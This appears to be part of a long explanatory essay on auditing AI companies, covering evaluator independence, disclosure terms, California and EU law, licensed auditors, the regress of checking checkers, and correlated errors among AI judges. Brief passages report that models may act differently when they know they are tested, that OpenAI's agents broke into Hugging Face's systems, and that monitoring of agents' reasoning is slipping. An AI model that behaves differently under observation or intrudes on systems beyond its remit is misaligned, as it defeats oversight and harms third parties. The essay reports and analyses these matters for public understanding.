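In both fields, an audit is less reliable when those being tested know about it in advance. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI company can fit its model to audit questions it sees early, and the model may behave differently during a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching.

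Random assignment would also be harder for AI. In its first year, the Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms that did much the same work. NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI, and a group that specialises in biology can't easily replace one that specialises in hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time where they need a long time to get to know a client. That would probably suit AI companies better than a new auditor every year.

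None of this justifies letting a company choose its own auditor. The trial showed that this arrangement can corrupt even a simple measurement, and a lenient auditor has more room to please the client when the measurement is disputed.

### Who audits AI companies, and who pays?

People who audit AI companies usually call themselves evaluators. Most of them test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, look for misbehaviour, or review a company's safety procedures. This work wouldn't establish whether an insurance assistant is right 92% of the time, but an auditor of confidence reports would need the company's cooperation, much as evaluators do.

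One of the best-known evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it says that access to their unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. These ties may be hard to avoid in such a small field, and readers know about them only because METR disclosed them.

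Other ties are more commercial. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. It isn't obvious how Accenture's promotion deal fits with that requirement.

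Even an unpaid auditor can lose its access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assemblymember, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. In Gujarat, random assignment removed this pressure because a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor.

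The company also decides how long the auditor has. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Without that disclosure, readers would have known only that an outside group had tested the model.

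### Who controls what the public learns?

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't reveal on their own what it had removed. Readers couldn't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

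Anthropic has given METR much more freedom. Under an agreement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture (its internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

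These terms apply only to the top level of Anthropic's three-level scheme, and METR is so far the only evaluator there. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a user reads that outsiders have evaluated Claude, it matters a lot which level they were at.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes this as "deep access", which can include source code, training data and discussions with researchers.

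thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in more detail. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

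Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. An auditor can learn a lot from employees the company would prefer it not to meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

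Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. A full description of a weakness could help attackers, and an evaluator could carry valuable designs to a competitor. An investor writing in the Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert decide what to withhold, and that the public version state the reasons and any serious disagreement between the company and the auditor. That would stop a company from using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but the public would have to trust the expert.

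Even if a company removes nothing, readers may be unable to check the auditor's conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses a risk report in which Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how its staff used its models. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on such evidence. Readers can then see where they are relying on METR's word, which is more than most audits offer, but they still can't check that evidence themselves.

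### What the law requires

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the most powerful AI companies must have evaluators working inside them and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Without such a definition, two registered auditors could do very different amounts of work.

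The EU has left similar gaps. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. A company could claim that four days with a finished model was appropriate, and an evaluator would have little basis to dispute this.

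On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, presented a White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty under it. The accord probably had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements in November.

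Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. He told NPR that the companies currently have all the bargaining power. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment. He may be right, but a company can also do the minimum when the assessment is voluntary. A legal minimum would at least prevent an evaluator who asked for 20 days from losing the work to one who accepted four.

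### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company also depends on what employees are willing to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over their contacts with outsiders. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research had also investigated, and Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI.

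The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to this person to disappear. OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and it denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

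The researchers dispute this. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property and that the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

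The published accounts don't settle who is right. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or out of ordinary caution. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

Whichever account is correct, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to say less to evaluators. Anthropic's agreement doesn't entirely avoid this problem. It encourages employees to share information with METR but excludes model architecture, the kind of information OpenAI suspected its researchers of leaking. An employee who thinks a new design will make a model harder to monitor may struggle to explain the danger without describing the design.

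### Licensed private auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license private auditors. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the proposal as follows:

1. The government sets safety standards that describe the results it wants.
2. It licenses private organisations to check whether AI companies meet them.
3. A company that volunteers for the scheme must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return gets some protection from lawsuits.
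4. An organisation that fails to ensure the standards can lose its licence.

Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Competition is also supposed to encourage the auditors to develop better tests.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects the auditors to compete on speed and cost instead. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined loans into packages and paid an agency to rate them. If someone at the agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. These agencies had government certification too, but they still gave high ratings to risky loans.

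Scholl argues that the rating agencies had little reason to behave differently. Refusing a rating lost them business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that supports his view of the incentives. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

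The comparison isn't exact. A licensed auditor could lose its licence, and some customers will want a strict audit because they would bear the losses from a lenient one. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), expects insurers and large corporate customers to demand audits for this reason. But when an AI system harms people who never bought it, the company and its customers might not bear the full cost. Scholl thinks some buyers would even prefer an auditor with minimal requirements.

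Changing who pays auditors is one way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that still chose its own auditor could choose a lenient one.

Random assignment would close that gap, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that Freedman's proposal relies on. The Gujarat trial suggests a partial answer. Its auditors couldn't win clients by being lenient, but they still had something to compete for, because in the second year they could earn more by being accurate.

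Paying an auditor for accuracy requires a later result to check the audit against. For confidence reports, that result often exists. If an auditor certifies that an assistant's calibration error is below 3 percentage points, a regulator could wait a year, compare the assistant's answers with insurers' decisions, and pay the auditor accordingly. The auditor would then have a track record of its own. For the rare disasters that worry Scholl, the result may come too late to help anyone.

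### Levels of assurance

A licence wouldn't tell the public how thorough a particular audit was. In January 2026, Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model, while Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning the evidence would be strong enough to support an agreement between countries.

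A treaty is a demanding standard because each country has to allow for the others cheating. An auditor working at Level 4 couldn't rely on a company's word that it had handed over every relevant record. SecureBio's four days with Astra would probably belong at Level 1. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond that, but METR has it only because Anthropic agreed, and METR can't publish everything it learns.

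AVERI may also have conflicts of interest. When it launched, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents these donors as people who know the problems from the inside and want more accountability. They may be, but an institute that helps define a good audit should face the same questions about its funding as the auditors.

"Independently verified" could describe a few days of testing on questions the company chose, or months of work by an auditor who was free to publish a bad result. A level printed next to the 92% would help the householder tell these apart, provided the company couldn't award the level itself.

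## Does every check rest on further trust?

A printed assurance level would tell the householder how thoroughly someone had audited her assistant. But somebody has to award the level, and she could ask who checked them, and then who checked the checkers. Philosophers call this kind of argument a regress. Applied to her 92%, it goes like this:

1. A verifier's approval is evidence that a confidence report is sound only if the verifier is reliable.
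2. Nobody is justified in relying on a verifier until someone has checked that it is reliable.
3. Every such check needs another verifier.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.
5. So nobody is ever justified in relying on a verified confidence report.

(A report is sound, for this purpose, if the assistant's figures are well calibrated.)

By the same reasoning, no one could rely on a thermometer, a dictionary or a doctor, so at least one of the premises is probably too strong. Weaker versions could still limit how much a check can achieve.

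### An unreliable check can still be evidence

The word "reliable" makes it sound as though a verifier either deserves belief or doesn't. In fact, a check provides evidence whenever sound reports pass it more often than unsound ones. Suppose the householder is 70% sure that her assistant's report is sound, and an auditor's check passes 95% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. In 1,000 cases like hers, the results would be:

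| | Sound reports | Unsound reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 700 | 300 |
| Pass | 665 | 60 |
| Fail | 35 | 240 |

Of the 725 reports that pass, 665 are sound, so a pass should raise her confidence from 70% to about 92%, and a fail should lower it to about 13%. The verdict is still well worth having even though this auditor has a poor record, approving one bad report in five.

She does need some reason to think the check treats sound and unsound reports differently. If it passed 95% of both, a pass would leave her confidence at 70%. Somebody has to estimate those two pass rates, and a defender of the regress will ask why she should believe the estimate.

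### Do you have to check a source first?

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes two others who think people can be justified in believing a source they haven't checked. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to be influenced by other people's opinions even without special information about their reliability. Goldman suspects they adopted these views partly because nobody seems to have enough first-hand experience to establish that other people's statements are generally true.

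Goldman leaves open that the alternative could work. A small child can see that adults are looking at the cat when they talk about it, so even a child may have evidence that people usually know what they're talking about. On either view, the householder can be justified in believing someone before she formally checks them.

But this starting trust is easy to lose. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. You have some justification for believing them. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The householder would be in a similar position if she learned that the auditor had never seen any of the assistant's answers.

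A default right to believe people also doesn't help when they disagree. If one auditor says the assistant's figures are sound and another says they are inflated, she can't accept both verdicts, so she needs evidence about the auditors.

### Checking experts through other experts

The obvious way for a layperson to check whether an expert is reliable is to ask other experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that this can give her good reasons for a belief, but that she still relies on experts and has "only extended and refined this reliance".

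Hardwig says the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence itself, since nobody can establish a fact merely by finding out what other people believe about it. For example, a regulator might rely on an auditor's report, and the auditor might rely on staff who read the insurers' decision letters. If nobody read the letters, adding a ministry and an international standards body to the chain would not make the report any better founded.

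Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who recorded 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took roughly another 50. The physicists then split into five groups to analyse it. One physicist trying to repeat all this work alone would never finish. Hardwig says many of such a paper's co-authors won't know how a particular number in it was reached.

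He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community knows them. Either way, a belief can be respectable even if the believer hasn't verified it.

Hardwig also concludes, more controversially, that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts and not make up her own mind. He allows exceptions when she has reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, he thinks she must either suspend judgement or form a belief on grounds that aren't rational.

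One objection is that experts may not deserve this much deference. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. He adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. This is a serious problem for an auditor who gives an opinion on whether a model is "safe". It matters less for one who counts how many of 1,000 answers matched the insurers' decisions, because counting requires little judgement once everyone has agreed on the marking rule.

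### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman thinks Hardwig overlooks how much a novice can find out. A householder may be unable to follow an auditor's reasons and still have her own reasons for thinking that one auditor's are better than another's. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

1. **The experts' arguments.** She may notice that one auditor answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, even if she can't judge the answers.
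2. **Agreement from other experts.** She can find out how many side with each auditor.
3. **Other experts' assessments of them.** These include qualifications and professional accreditation.
4. **Interests and biases.** She can ask who pays each auditor.
5. **Track records.** She can look at how often each has been right before.

A layperson's ways of judging an expert have weaknesses. A well-coached speaker can seem to win an argument. Qualifications depend on the people who award them, and experts who agree may have copied each other. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The funding doesn't prove that any particular report is wrong, but a reader can find out who paid for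 a study without knowing any medicine.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and they are the clearest case of a check that doesn't need another expert. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that date will know whether it happened. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, ordinary people can conclude that she knows something they don't, without learning astronomy.

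The householder's insurer will eventually send her a letter that she can read herself, so not every check needs another verifier, unless we count her own reading as one. But the letter settles only one case, and judging the assistant's calibration would take many.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to research the witnesses. But if people establish that a few experts are good, they can place some confidence in others whom those experts have trained or recommended. He calls his conclusion a cause for neither elation nor gloom.

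*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) takes the more pessimistic view that attempts to solve the problem may not reliably leave people with better-justified judgements. That may be true in the hardest cases, where both experts are well qualified and have no obvious bias or accessible record. It seems less convincing when one auditor has worked for free and published every result, while the other is paid by the company and has published nothing.

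### Would it help to publish everything?

Another way to stop the regress would be to make the evidence public, so that nobody has to rely on a chosen few. The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that this produces trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she recalls Confucius's advice that a ruler who can't keep weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. In another passage of the lectures, quoted in C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, she argues that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". For instance, an employer who expects a reference to be published may write something bland and useless, and publishing it then gives the public no more reason to believe it.

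Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because publicity may also change what experts do. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't understand or assess many of the experts' real reasons.
3. So experts come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

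He gives several examples in which a simple public measure replaced a more complicated aim. For much of its existence, the website Charity Navigator rated charities mainly on how little they spent on running costs. Donors could easily understand this measure, but some charities cut so many staff that they could no longer work properly. The US State Department's reports on sex trafficking count arrests and convictions. A country that prevents trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it can appear to be doing worse.

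If the public judged an AI company only by its calibration error, the company would face a similar temptation, since it could meet the target by putting the same percentage on every answer.

Nguyen also gives the best reply to O'Neill, which is that distrust is often reasonable. Openness can reveal bias and corruption that experts would prefer to hide. He thinks close surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the watchers are careful and well-intentioned. Letting other experts do the watching reduces the distortion, since they can follow the real reasons, but it won't satisfy somebody who distrusts the whole profession.

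Nguyen's argument is also somewhat weaker when the public measure is close to what people want to know. Running costs are a poor guide to how much good a charity does, but calibration is much closer to what the householder wants to know, especially alongside a measure such as the Brier score. Judging whether an answer was right is the difficult part, and the expertise Nguyen wants to protect still matters there.

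Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued in his book *The Audit Society* that an audit gives the public someone new to trust, the auditor, whose work most people never see. In *The Audit Society — Second Thoughts* (2000), he conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the rapid growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon.

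In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, he wrote that demanding audits are necessary because fraud and waste tend to grow without strict outside oversight. But he objected that formal audits had displaced more local, face-to-face kinds of accountability. Moving trust to an auditor can also be an improvement, since an auditor with nothing to gain from a high score is easier to trust than the company selling the assistant.

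### A second tool

Software has a version of this regress because people check programs with other programs. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler, the tool that turns readable source code into a runnable program, can be rigged to insert hidden instructions that nobody will find by reading the compiler's source code. He concluded, in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of source code scrutiny will protect people from using untrusted code. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important.

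The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a way to catch this, called diverse double-compiling. You compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated source, then use the resulting program to compile the same source code again. The final result should exactly match the suspect compiler unless that compiler contains a hidden instruction, which would normally show up as a difference.

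Wheeler's test works even if the second compiler is flawed or not especially trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick as the first. To defeat the test, someone would have to rig two unrelated tools in matching ways, which is much harder than rigging one. The test still requires some trust, but less than relying on a single compiler does.

An auditor could ask two teams to write separate programs that calculate the assistant's calibration error from the same records. A bug in one program would probably make their results differ. But if both teams had copied the same faulty formula or received the same falsified records, their results would agree and still be wrong.

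### What a second check adds

The value of a second check depends on what it does with the bad reports that got past the first. The calculation is easiest with odds. The householder starts at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3 that the report is sound. Each pass changes the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of sound reports that pass ÷ share of unsound reports that pass)

For the auditor's check, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. One pass takes the odds to about 11 to 1, which is the 92% found earlier. For a second check, both shares must refer to reports that have already passed the first one. Here are four possibilities:

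| Second check | Passes these sound reports | Passes these unsound reports | Chance that the report is sound after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 95% | 20% | 98% |
| Shares some blind spots | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Shares every blind spot | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Usually repeats the first verdict without looking | 80% | 80% | 92% |

Goldman proves the general point behind the last two rows with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him. A follower who agrees with him only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if that follower is no more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong.

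A verifier may also pass reports without testing them. Suppose the test passes every sound report and no unsound one, but there is a 10% chance that the verifier doesn't run it and passes everything. Of 1,000 reports, all 700 sound ones will pass, and so will, on average, 30 of the 300 unsound ones. A pass therefore raises the householder's confidence that a report is sound from 70% to about 96% (700 out of 730). Asking the same verifier again won't raise it further, because a verifier who passes everything will pass the report a second time.

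If the honest version of the verifier repeats the imperfect test, with its rates of 95% and 20%, on fresh samples of answers, her confidence reaches about 95% after four passes and then starts to fall, dropping to about 87% after 30 passes in a row. This happens because an honest verifier would fail even a sound report about once in 20 attempts, so a long unbroken run of passes makes it more likely that nobody is checking.

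Testing the verifier is more useful. A consumer group could submit a report it knows is unsound, disguised as an ordinary one from a paying client. If the verifier rejects it, the group knows that the verifier doesn't pass everything. The group doesn't need to understand the verifier's methods, but it does need a report whose faults are beyond dispute.

Alternatively, a second auditor could inspect the first verifier. Suppose it always clears an honest verifier and catches a pass-everything verifier 80% of the time. If it clears the first verifier, the 96% ceiling rises to about 99.1%.

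The second auditor may also need checking. If there is a 10% chance that this auditor clears everybody too, the ceiling falls only to about 98.7%. Doubt about the first verifier lowered it by about four percentage points, while the same doubt about the second lowers it by less than half a point. A third auditor would matter even less. The householder doesn't need an endless series of checks, because the later ones would hardly change her decision about the builder.

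All this assumes that the auditors can go wrong separately. If both depend on the same client for work, whatever corrupts one may corrupt the other, and the second inspection could add very little. The percentages are also guesses, because nobody can look up the chance that a verifier passes everything. Someone who put that chance at 50% would get a ceiling of about 82%. I think the regress still has some force here, since at some point the householder has to start from a judgement she can't fully justify.

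### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Companies often use one AI model to check another because models are quick and cheap. This helps less if the models make many of the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, but voting should have cancelled out many of the errors if they had been unrelated.

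Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer that would attract almost anyone, so not all of this agreement shows that the models are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway, then compares that estimate with how often the pair's answers do match. The correction helps explain why models agree, but it doesn't help a householder who has received the same wrong answer twice.

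Several studies look at AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel counts as 2.18 independent judges. If r were 0, it would count as nine.

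All nine judges were right on 290 items, or 29%, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. If the judges gave the same wrong answer on all 51 items, a unanimous verdict would have been right only about 85% of the time. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for about half of these shared failures.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in a panel of ten judges, which was worth 3.51 independent judges on one set of comparisons and 3.36 and 2.89 on two others. Using models from different families, changing the prompt style or changing the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

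Switching to a different type of judge may not get rid of shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with a decision model on 84 items that the decision model had got wrong with high confidence. On 73 of them, the language models' median verdict was the same wrong answer. These were the decision model's most confident errors, so other judges may be unusually likely to make them too. On a medical benchmark, where the comparison covered all 92 of another judge's errors, three language models repeated 55.8% of them, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

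Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event will surprise every good forecaster. The human range also comes from earlier research on other questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The models tested are also old now.

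Newer models won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer substantially more often if they were individually more accurate, or if they shared a developer or basic architecture. A company that checks its assistant with the most accurate model available may therefore be using one that is likely to share the assistant's remaining mistakes. A weaker model might make more varied mistakes, but it would also miss more errors, so there is no simple rule for choosing.

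If the householder asks a second assistant about her bath and it disagrees with the first, she learns that at least one of them is wrong. She learns much less if they agree. She would get a more independent check by reading the clause herself or by phoning the insurer, provided the person who answers isn't also relying on a chatbot.
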